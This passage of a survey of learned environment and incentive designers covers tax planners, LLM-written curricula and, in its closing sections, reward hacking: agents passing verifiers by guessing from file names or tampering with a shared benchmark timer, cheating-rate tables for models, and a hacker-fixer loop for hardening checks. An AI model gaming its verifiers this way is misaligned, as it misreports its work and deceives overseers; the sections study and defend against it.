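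In the example, let the planner's only weight be the fine and each player's only weight be its probability of cooperating. Raising the fine by 1 raises the push towards cooperation by 1. Welfare is $2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is $3 - 2q$, or 2.5 when the other player cooperates a quarter of the time. The planner's gradient is then $2.5\eta$ for each player, so the planner raises the fine. The gradient stays positive even at full cooperation, so the fine would keep growing. To limit this, Baumann and colleagues subtract a term from the planner's objective that is proportional to the size of the expected incentives. This term is small when players rarely defect, because they rarely incur the fine, so the planner can keep the fine as a deterrent with little reduction in its objective.

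### When the incentives stop

If the designer withdraws the fine once both players cooperate, the derivative returns to $-1 - q$. The temptation to defect is strongest when the other player always cooperates, which makes the derivative $-2$. Players who almost always cooperate may respond slowly because they rarely try defecting, but the gradient always favors defection.

Baumann and colleagues tested this in three games, with players who initially cooperated a quarter of the time. Their prisoner's dilemma gave a lone defector a payoff of 4 instead of 5, so any fine above 1 would have been enough. In Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the stag hunt, it takes two hunters to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

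| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner, 4,000 episodes | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner, 4,000 episodes | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner switched off, 4,000 more | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The planner first rewarded cooperation, when few players cooperated and so few rewards were needed, and later switched to punishing defection. The incentives it actually applied fell towards zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner still had to stay in place because the threat of punishment kept the players cooperating.

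In the stag hunt, cooperation continued after the incentives ended because it was already a Nash equilibrium of the original game. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is worthwhile if the other player does so more than half the time. The players started at 25%, so the planner only had to raise that rate above half. Temporary incentives can therefore move learners to a better equilibrium that already exists, but in a game without one, the incentives have to continue.

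These tests are very small, and most of them gave the planner exact gradients, which requires access to the players' weights. When the planner estimated gradients from play instead, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it stayed at 96.0% in the stag hunt. The planner also gave much larger incentives.

### Varying the payoffs at random

Getting learners across such a threshold does not always need a designer. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied riskier stag hunts, in which a hunter left alone with the stag suffers a large loss. Suppose two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter loses 10. The stag is then worth hunting only if the other player does so more than 11 times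 in 12. Tang and colleagues prove that policy gradient training from random starting policies finds the stag equilibrium with probability at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 + 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the gain from hunting the stag with a partner instead of catching a hare, divided by the loss from hunting it alone. In this example $\varepsilon = 1/11$ and the limit is about 16%. If the lone hunter loses 100, it is about 2%.

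Their remedy is to change the payoffs at random:

1. Draw several sets of payoffs from a fixed distribution.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set.
3. Evaluate every pair in the original game and keep the best.
4. Continue training that pair on the original payoffs.

In the matrix game, if payoffs are drawn uniformly between -1 and 1, the probability that at least one of $N$ draws produces a pair that hunts the stag is at least $1 - 0.6^N$. With ten draws, this probability is above 99%, however dangerous the original game is.

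The method also worked in larger games. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a 5 by 5 grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone, and earn 2 for eating an apple. Standard training and several exploration methods produced strategies with lower payoffs. With randomized payoffs, the agents often learned to stand together and wait for the monster. After further training on the original payoffs, they learned a better strategy of meeting first and then moving towards the monster together.

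In one version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones, agents trained only on the original rewards earned 3.3 on average. The best pair from the randomized games earned 6.0, and 8.9 after further training. That pair had trained with no reward for eating each other. In a version that penalized lost mass, the improvement was only from 3.8 to 4.3.

This method draws payoffs from a fixed distribution, and the results of one draw do not influence the next, so it has no learned designer. It is closer to domain randomization applied to rewards, although each draw trains its own agents. Someone also has to list the events that earn reward, so that the algorithm has a few weights to vary. As that list grew, random draws would become less useful, just as random walls rarely form a maze, and a learned designer would help more.

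### A simulated economy with a learned tax planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trained a planner for a much larger problem. Its simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has four or ten workers who move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action requires labour. Workers are rewarded for gaining coins, with each additional coin worth less, and penalised for labour. Less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build houses.

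An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in multiples of 5%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner observes prices, incomes and what each worker owns, but not the workers' skills. The simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

The planner's reward was either an average of the workers' utilities, weighted towards those with low incomes, or the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, rescaled to equal 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. For example, if two workers have 10 and 90 coins, equality is 0.2 and the product is 20. If taxes lead them to finish with 30 and 60 coins instead, the total is smaller, but equality is 0.67 and the product rises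 to 60.

### Keeping two learners stable

Training the planner and the workers together is unstable because the workers adapt to the current taxes while the planner adjusts those taxes to the workers' current behaviour. Responding only to current behaviour can also reduce later reward. In a small game from *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), a leader that keeps choosing its highest-reward action eventually loses all its reward, because the follower learns to go elsewhere.

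The workers have a degenerate strategy of their own. Most actions cost labour and few earn income, so a beginner can learn that doing nothing is best, and high taxes make this more likely. A longer preprint, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), gives the staged training that prevents it:

1. The workers train for tens of millions of steps without taxes, while the cost of labour rises gradually from a low level.
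2. Taxes begin with a maximum rate of 10%, and the limit rises over the next 27 million steps.
3. A strong entropy bonus keeps the planner's choices nearly random at first, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
4. The bonus weakens over 50 million steps, which lets the planner start optimizing, and both sides continue for the rest of a billion steps.

Even with these stages, the planner's reward fluctuated early in training and began to improve only after about 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues weakened the bonus too quickly, the planner did not improve at all. One reason is that the behavior of poorly trained workers was a misleading guide to each schedule's effects.

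The workers also received ten times as many updates per round as the planner, with a learning rate three times as high. Monette and colleagues' convergence proof required the opposite, a designer that learns much faster than the agent. Their designer has to keep up with the agent because it targets the agent's current weaknesses, while a tax planner has to learn more slowly than the workers because it needs to find out how they behave after they have adjusted.

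In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the time between tax revisions affects welfare. They used a language model to play both the planner and up to 100 workers, all of whom learned from a written record of past results without any change to the model's weights. Welfare reached 62.3% of the optimum when the planner revised taxes every 8 steps and 90.0% when it revised them every 128 steps. Waiting 256 steps brought no further gain. The slower schedules also had longer runs, but the planner made a similar number of revisions at 8 and 128 steps (roughly 39 and 47), so most of the improvement probably came from giving the workers time to adapt.

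### Tax results and tax gaming

Zheng and colleagues first checked their planner in a simpler economy, where each of 100 workers chooses once how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy, and the planner closely matched the formula's rates and the welfare they produced.

In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by more than 8% on weighted utility and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16% gain for equality and productivity. The planner also did better than a simplified US federal tax schedule and no tax, although in one layout its lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant on one objective. Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar schedules,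 which suggests that the early swings did not cause the planner to settle on an arbitrary one.

The comparison with Saez was reasonably demanding, because his formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and the researchers searched for the value that gave the best welfare. That value was about 3, whereas a standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87. They attribute much of this gap to trade, which the formula leaves out. When the tax rate on a high bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less material, so the workers who sold it earned less even though their own rates had not changed.

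High earners learned to game the taxes by moving income between years. This worked because the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on a wide range above them. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. The researchers saw no such gaming under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings bring no advantage.

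The learned planner lost more revenue to gaming than the other systems did, but its net revenue was still the highest. One would hope for this result from training the two sides together, because the planner optimized against workers who were already exploiting its tax schedules. Its robustness covers only the tricks available in the simulation, where workers could, for example, shift income between years but not hide it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on how welfare is measured and on workers not responding in ways outside the modelled actions. Zheng and colleagues advise against applying the results to real economies.

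### Training against a model of the players

Several recent systems avoid the instability by training the planner against a fixed model of how the players respond. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) learns a model that infers players' hidden traits, such as skill, from their behaviour and predicts how they will respond to new incentives. A planner trained partly inside that model outperformed standard reinforcement learning in tax design, team coordination and choosing where to build facilities.

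*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) replaces learning players with a pretrained network that predicts an equilibrium for any game up to a certain size. A second network proposes payoffs, the first predicts how players would behave, and the error in the result is backpropagated through the prediction to improve the proposal. For each type of problem, one trained network handles games with two to sixteen actions per player. The method assumes that players reach the predicted equilibrium, but in a game with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt, learning agents might reach a different one.

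In the most convincing test so far, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), groups of four people shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner divides some or all of the pool among the players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200, and the game ends early if the pool runs out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played under simple rules, then trained a planner on these imitations to maximize the total that players kept.

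With new human players, the planner produced a total about 150% greater than the best simple rule, which gave each player a share in proportion to what they had just returned. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The planner usually excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

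A fixed model of the players could fail under rules unlike those it learned from, but here the imitations predicted human results well even for rules absent from their training data. The researchers also copied the planner's main habit into a formula. If player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the last round and the pool holds $R$, that player receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \Big(\frac{R}{200}\Big)^{22}$$

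The rule splits a full pool equally, but when the pool holds 180 units, it splits only about 10% equally and bases the rest on what players returned. In a second experiment, this rule did about as well as the learned planner, with less inequality. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) similarly turns a learned planner into readable rules, for players connected in a network.

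Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner using data from the new games. It earned more than the formula, again with more inequality, but players preferred the formula and rated it as fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may have contributed, because they explained how the formula worked but described only the aim of the learned planner.

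## Language models as environment designers

PAIRED's designer started with random weights, placed walls in a grid and received one number as feedback. A language model can read a log of the agent's failed attempts and respond with new settings, a program or a task described in ordinary words. It also has knowledge from its earlier training, so it can put a locked door in a maze and a key nearby without first learning by trial and error that keys open doors.

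With this freedom, a language model may write a program that crashes, contradicts its own instructions or rewards the wrong answer, whereas a maze generator always produces a working maze, even if the goal is sometimes out of reach.

Systems differ most in what the designer outputs. The most restricted designers only set the parameters of an existing generator. Others write whole environments as code, or write tasks in words, sometimes along with a simulated user's replies. Li and colleagues call writing environments as code symbolic synthesis, and contrast it with neural synthesis, in which a neural network produces the environment's responses. Code is more reliable, but a network can respond in situations nobody programmed. Some systems mix the two. In *EAU* (October 2026), a language model reads the agent's attempts and the training statistics, then makes programmed changes to a simulated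 user, the environment and the training settings.

### Settings for a puzzle generator

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, one small language model, Qwen3-4B, is both the agent and the designer. As the agent, it writes out a path for each of several pieces on a grid with holes. Every piece must reach its own goal without colliding or falling into a hole, and a piece may wait a turn to let another pass.

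The designer controls three numbers for each grid size from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10:

$$C = \{(r_s, h_s, w_s)\}_{s \,=\, 3\times 3,\, \dots,\, 10\times 10}$$

Here $r_s$ is the share of training puzzles that have size $s$, $h_s$ is the share of squares that are holes, and $w_s$ is the share of puzzles in which at least one piece has to wait. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The generator makes 4,000 puzzles from the current settings, which are random in the first round.
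2. The model trains on them by reinforcement learning. A plan must pass eight validity checks to earn any credit for accuracy, and shorter valid plans earn more.
3. A program tests the model on a fixed set of validation puzzles and counts its failures by grid size and type, such as collisions or moves off the grid.
4. The model reads these counts and proposes settings for the next round.
5. A program corrects the proposal if it breaks a constraint, for example if the shares do not add up to 1.

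All the training puzzles had two pieces. The researchers then tested the model on puzzles with three, four and five. The table shows the percentage of valid plans.

| Training | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| One random configuration | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Self-designed, with full training details in the prompt | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |
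| Designed by the untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Self-designed, with the best prompt | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

With the best prompt, self-designed settings beat random ones by 11 percentage points on three-piece puzzles and by less than 4 points on five-piece puzzles. Both are relative gains of about a quarter, so the method still helped on harder puzzles, although the model failed more than four-fifths of the hardest ones.

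This comparison doesn't show that the settings had to change during training. The baseline was a single random configuration, which may have been a poor one. The researchers did not test a sensible hand-chosen mixture or the model's final settings from the start. Some of the gain could come from better data.

Comparing designers gives better evidence. Results were worse when the untrained Qwen3-4B chose the settings than when the current checkpoint (the latest saved version of the model in training) did. The untrained model used its whole first budget on grids of 6 by 6 or smaller. The checkpoint kept every size in use, but gave the largest grids only 5% of the puzzles and then 3%, because they were too hard to teach it much, and moved part of the budget to 7 by 7. The researchers think training improved the model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. It may also have become better at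 judging which puzzles are hard for any model. Having the checkpoint design puzzles for a different model would help separate these explanations.

The prompt mattered as much as the designer. The best of six versions contained the failure counts, general guidelines, earlier settings with their results, and a note on how far training had progressed. Some additions hurt performance. When the history included the random starting settings, the model stayed close to them, as if they were recommended. When the model received its own summary of why it had chosen the previous settings, it followed the summary even where the failure counts contradicted it. Adding full details of the reinforcement learning method made the results worse than leaving the random configuration unchanged. With weaker prompts, the model also tended to change nearly every setting, which lowered the agent's success on sizes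 it had been handling well.

In the reported experiments, GPT and Gemini only solved puzzles, without any training on them, although the paper's introduction describes the 4-billion-parameter model as a better designer than both. The best of the large models, Kimi K2.5, produced valid plans for 46.2% of the three-piece puzzles.

### Tasks of matched difficulty

A designer can also learn from the results of its own tasks. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one as the agent and one as the designer. The designer writes a task, such as a request that requires several software tools, along with descriptions of the tools and either a reference answer or a program to check the agent's answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, contrasts this approach with systems such as Absolute Zero Reasoner and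 R-Zero, which propose new tasks but keep a fixed way of checking them.

The agent attempts a batch of $n$ variations of a task. If it succeeds on $k$ of them, its estimated success rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and the designer's reward is

$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\!\big(-\beta(\hat p - \alpha)^2\big)$$

The target $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls as $p$ moves away from it. This reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability, because $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p - \tfrac12)^2$, but here the score is used to train a model to write new tasks instead of to select from random levels.

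The designer improves by fine-tuning on its own past tasks, each weighted in proportion to $e^{R_{\text{env}}}$. Guo and colleagues leave out any batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target, and this cutoff probably influences the training data more than the weights do. With $\beta = 10$, for instance, a batch at the edge of the permitted range gets a weight only 9% below the maximum.

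Success rates from a few attempts are noisy. Suppose the true rates for two tasks are at distances $\Delta_1 < \Delta_2$ from the target. Guo and colleagues prove that after $n$ attempts at each, the probability of ranking them in the wrong order is at most

$$4\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2\, n\big)$$

For tasks with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.8, this bound drops below 5% only after about 220 attempts at each task. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem guarantees little for small batches.

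After training, the agent averaged 53.6% across five benchmarks, compared with 33.0% for the untrained model. Its score rose from 14.2% to 54.5% on household tasks in a text-based world and from 7.0% to 41.8% on a test of function calling. Both of these scores measure single steps or turns, which are easier to get right than a whole task. On travel planning, the score rose only from 14.3% to 16.6%.

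GenEnv tests whether the designer's adaptation mattered by using three kinds of control on the function-calling benchmark. In the first, the designer wrote all its tasks before training. In the second, it wrote new tasks throughout training but never learned from the results. The third used tasks that a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in advance. GenEnv scored 12.3% higher than the second control, which is the clearest evidence for adaptation because both supplied fresh tasks but only GenEnv adjusted their difficulty. Its lead over the Gemini control was smaller, at 0.458 to 0.438, but the Gemini set had about 3.3 times as much synthetic data.

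The agent's success rate on the generated tasks started at 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%. The correct answers became about 50% longer, which the researchers take as a sign of harder tasks, though longer answers are not always harder to produce. Like learnability, this reward can favour tasks that depend on luck.

### A designer and a policy writer in competition

An agent that keeps adapting to new environments may forget how to handle old ones. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping every policy. It uses GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the agent's policies as Python programs, so neither the designer nor the agent trains a neural network.

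In each round, the policy writer produces several variants of the latest policy, and the algorithm keeps the one that does best on the latest level. Every stored policy then plays every stored level 100 times. If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ on level $j$, the algorithm chooses the probability $p_i$ of using each policy to maximize the worst result on any level:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \min_j \; \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

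The designer then writes several variants of the latest level, and the algorithm adds the one where this mixture does worst. The two sides therefore play a zero-sum game, and $p^*$ is the policy side's equilibrium strategy for the levels and policies found so far.

Suppose the older of two policies always solves the first level but solves the second only 20% of the time, while the newer one solves the first 40% of the time and the second 80%. Using only the newer policy gives a worst-case success rate of 40%, and an even mixture gives 50%. Using the older policy a third of the time gives 60% on both levels, the highest worst-case rate any mixture of the two can reach. However, the agent draws one policy at the start of each attempt and keeps it throughout, so the mixture preserves old skills without combining them. On each level, one of the two policies would do better alone.

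Sygkounas and colleagues tested the method on mazes with keys and doors, on navigation around obstacles and in a driving simulator. They compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies. The equilibrium mixture did better on the growing collection of levels when the latest policy had forgotten earlier ones. On three standard mazes outside that collection, both the latest policy and the equilibrium mixture always succeeded. In an unfamiliar driving town, the latest policy scored 0.62, the equilibrium mixture 0.71 and the equal mixture 0.13. The first two scores are averages over only two runs and varied by 0.09 and 0.05, so the equilibrium mixture's advantage over the latest policy in driving is uncertain.

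All three methods adapt their levels, so these comparisons test ways of choosing policies. In a further experiment, GPT-5.2 failed when asked to write policies for the hardest levels directly, which suggests that the easier levels before them were useful. A fixed sequence of levels might have worked as well, but Sygkounas and colleagues did not test one.

### Regret measured with hints

PAIRED cannot detect a weakness that its two learners share. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, replaced the second learner with a hint. Their language model writes an environment as a Python program, including its rules, rewards and answer checks. In a separate step it reads the program's source code and writes a few sentences of advice, with instructions not to reveal the exact answer. The same model then acts as the agent and plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.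 The estimated regret of environment $e$ with hint $h$ is

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

where $\bar r_A$ is the agent's average return. The difference is near zero if the agent succeeds or fails either way, and large if it succeeds only with help. Because the hint writer has read the source code, it can supply knowledge that the agent lacks.

In one example, the agent has to find the right settings for an audio system. The hint narrows the range of values to try, and the average return rises from 0.30 to 0.65.

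Regret accounts for only 40% of the designer's actual reward, and a regret of 0.15 is enough to earn that full share. The other 60% depends on difficulty. The designer receives all of it when the agent succeeds in 40% to 60% of its attempts without the hint, and the amount falls to zero over the next 25 percentage points on either side. An environment that the agent solves only with the hint therefore earns a reward of 0.4, while one that it solves half the time without the hint earns 0.6 even if the hint is useless. This favors half-solved environments, which give the agent some successes to learn from, over those where it is stuck and a hint would help.

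Liu and colleagues also have the designer start each new environment from a document drawn from a large collection of mathematical and scientific texts, and give it a memory of up to 200 earlier environments and their regret. The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning after training on generated games.

| Training environments | Average score |
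|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| New ones from an untrained designer with no memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 51.4 |
| Hand-built set with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Trained designer without memory | 53.2 |
| Trained designer without documents | 53.5 |
| Trained designer with a different reward | 55.9 |
| Full system | 58.3 |

The full system clearly beat both the hand-built set and the fixed set from a stronger model. Without its memory or its documents, the trained designer did little better than either set, so adaptation alone gave little advantage over good fixed data. Without the documents, the designer once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

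The alternative reward scored each environment by how far the agent's result was from its recent average for that type of task. Replacing it with the blend of regret and difficulty raised the average by 2.4 points, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from regret. The low score in the second row is harder to explain, because the untrained designer lacked both training and memory, and a fixed set of environments from the same model did no harm. The researchers selected each version's best checkpoint by its score on these benchmarks, which probably inflates all the trained results somewhat.

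Even late in training, the agent won between 20% and 80% of its attempts on only about a third of the environments. The designer's output did change in other ways. The share of physics games that printed the governing formula in the opening text fell from 25% to 5%, although the instructions for writing games stayed the same.

The researchers prove that, at any pure Nash equilibrium of an idealized version of the game, the agent performs as well as possible on every valid environment. In this version, the designer earns reward only for regret, a hint always lets the agent reach the best possible return, and the agent can learn to do equally well without the hint. In practice, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, partly because some hints misled them.

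A version for software tools raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score on one multi-step benchmark from 62.0% to 75.9%. The researchers compared this version only with the untrained model and with published results for other systems, which used different data and sometimes different base models. These results therefore provide less evidence about adaptation than the game results do.

### Adapting worlds inside an existing engine

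A language model can also design training for a much smaller agent. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, an ordinary neural network learns to play Craftax, a survival game with mining, crafting and combat. A language model with fixed weights writes code that changes the starting situation, some of the rules and the goal, but not the game engine.

The agent reached an average return of 48.55 in the full game, compared with 41.59 for ordinary training without a curriculum, the best alternative. It defeated a gnome warrior in about 15% of attempts, and the alternatives never did. Part of the advantage comes from the designer's greater freedom, because the level-replay and learnability methods could only choose among random terrain layouts. When the designer could set goals but not starting situations or rules, the return fell to 42.82.

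Removing the agent's results and the description of an earlier level from the designer's prompt reduced the return to 41.12. New levels therefore did not help when the designer lacked this information. Because the test removed both kinds of information together, it cannot show how much of the gain came from feedback about the agent.

The agent in these levels also tended to collect the game's easy early rewards and ignore the level's own goal. The designer then had no way to distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was not pursuing. To correct this, the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent return in the full game.

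*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) applies a similar idea to realistic 3D cities. A coding model builds the scenes, and a second language model learns to navigate them by writing down rules after its failures. Neither model's weights change. The eight difficulty levels are based on path length and the number of obstacles, and the navigator moves to the next level when it passes a success threshold. After this practice, it succeeded on 90% of test tasks, compared with 72% after practice at a fixed difficulty and 50% with no practice. These results support adjusting the difficulty, but they do not show that a language model is needed to decide when, since a short program could apply the same threshold.

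### Making tasks harder without studying the agent

In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study agents that work through a computer's command line. They question whether the designer should look at the agent's failures at all, arguing that a designer guided by failures can cover only situations the agent has already reached and runs out of material as failures become rare.

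They instead define difficulty without reference to the agent. If a solution applies skill $\kappa_t$ in scenario $\sigma_{t-1}$ at step $t$, and the task's goal is $g$, its difficulty is

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(-\log p(\sigma_{t-1}\mid g) - \log p(\kappa_t \mid \sigma_{t-1}, g)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, and $p$ measures how common a scenario or skill is in general, which a language model can estimate by searching the web. A task therefore becomes harder if it has more steps or involves a less common scenario or skill. The designer makes one of these changes at a time, turning each task into a series of harder versions.

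Training on these series improved two open models by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Fan and colleagues report that their method also did better than designing tasks around the agent's failures. The agent's results still affect the order of the tasks, though not their content, because the agent moves to a harder version only after succeeding in more than six of eight attempts.

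Fan and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the Craftax result, where a designer without information about the agent brought no gain. One possible reason is that their designer always modifies an earlier task, while the Craftax designer lost access to its earlier level when its feedback was removed. Making small changes to tasks that already work may account for some of the benefit that other researchers attribute to information about the agent.

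### Checking that generated tasks are valid

The more a designer can write, the more there is to check. The table lists the main checks in each system and some errors that could still get through.

| System | Main checks | Possible remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| *From Trainee to Trainer* | A path-finding algorithm underlies the generator | Settings that teach little |
| Guo and colleagues | Tool calls run, the output has the right format and the checker does not crash | A wrong reference answer |
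| Sygkounas and colleagues | Levels use prewritten functions meant to keep them solvable | A case that the functions do not cover |
| Liu and colleagues | The program starts, resets and accepts a few test actions | A game with no solution or a wrong answer |
| *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* | The agent plays briefly to find code that crashes | A goal that cannot be reached |
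| *SIMWORLD STUDIO* | A map of walkable areas connects the start to the goal, and other programs check the scene | A scene that does not match the request |
| Fan and colleagues | A reference solution passes, an empty one fails and a review finds no problems | A checker that accepts a shortcut |

Solvability matters most for Sygkounas and colleagues, because their designer would otherwise favour impossible levels, as the worst-case designer does in mazes. Scores based on regret or matched difficulty give some protection against impossible tasks, but they do not protect against a wrong answer key that the agent matches half the time. For tool tasks, Liu and colleagues also test whether the success conditions run without errors, then use a language model to look for conditions that no tool could satisfy.

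Publicly available tasks have similar problems. Fan and colleagues collected 47,678 command-line environments and kept only 127 after checking their quality, solvability and difficulty. Li and colleagues note that methods for checking correctness are more developed than methods for checking diversity, complexity and realism.

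## Repairing reward checks that agents can cheat

A generated task can run without errors and come with a correct reference solution, yet still give full reward to an agent that didn't do the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a task that asks for a script to diagnose failing disks from their sensor readings. One agent's script ignored the readings and guessed from the disks' names, which contained words such as "healthy" and "failing", and the verifier accepted it. The task was reasonable, so the repair has to change the verifier.

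### Why new levels leave the flaw in place

Many training tasks share their checking code. In KernelBench, a set of tasks in which an agent writes fast programs for graphics processors, the same code times every program. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that an agent that tampers with the timer can therefore fake an enormous speedup on all of the tasks. If a designer adds new tasks with the same timer, the agent can cheat on those too.

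Harder tasks can even make cheating more attractive. Let $h(\theta)$ be the probability that an honest attempt at level $\theta$ passes, and $a$ the probability that a cheat passes. If the flaw is in shared code, $a$ is about the same on every level, and cheating earns more wherever

$$a > h(\theta)$$

Suppose a trick works 60% of the time. Honest work earns more than the trick on tasks the agent can solve 80% of the time, but less on harder tasks it can solve only 30% of the time. A designer that makes tasks harder lowers the success rate of honest work, $h(\theta)$, but leaves the trick's success rate, $a$, unchanged.

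Choosing levels by learnability can make cheating worse. If the agent relies on a trick that works half the time, the level gets the highest possible learnability score, so the designer would have the agent practise the trick.

### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for current models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The table gives the rates reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which cover 25 test scenarios.

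| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that three other OpenAI models ranked between Astra and the two Claude models, while models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had double-digit cheating rates. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 such opportunities a day would cheat almost daily.

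Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because each test contains different opportunities to cheat. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% to 13.9% in 13 older models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Exploits are also becoming more elaborate, with more steps, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

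These figures cover how often models choose to cheat, while audits measure how often they could. Zeng and colleagues told three models to find shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifiers' code. The models cheated successfully on 409 tasks, or 22%, and many of those tasks had several independent flaws. A language model judged whether each passing attempt was a cheat, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. In June, Zhong and colleagues had reported 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968, from the same number of successful cheats. The two papers' counts differ only in the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, possibly because they removed duplicate tasks differently.

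Verifiers can also accept wrong answers from agents that are not trying to cheat. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model for faulty bug fixes that would still pass a project's tests. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a training collection. Across 134 published sets of model results, success rates averaged 14 percentage points higher on the 14 SWE-bench tasks with weak tests than on other tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that weak tests inflate scores, though all 134 sets of results cover the same 49 tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks would affect every result.

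### How the hacker-fixer loop works

Zeng and colleagues tested a method that uses several language models in different roles. A hacker tries to cheat, a fixer changes the environment to stop it, and a solver does the task honestly. The fixer is the designer here and the hacker stands in for the agent, but none of the models learns during the process. The method assumes that the fixer is trying to make a genuine repair.

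An environment $T = (I, R, V, O)$ consists of an instruction $I$, a workspace $R$ where the agent acts, a verifier $V$, and a list $O$ of the workspace files that the verifier receives. The fixer may change every part except the instruction.

1. **Isolate the verifier.** A program runs the reference solution in a disposable workspace and records which files change. From then on, the verifier runs in a separate workspace and receives only the listed files. A solver with access to the reference solution checks that the task still works.
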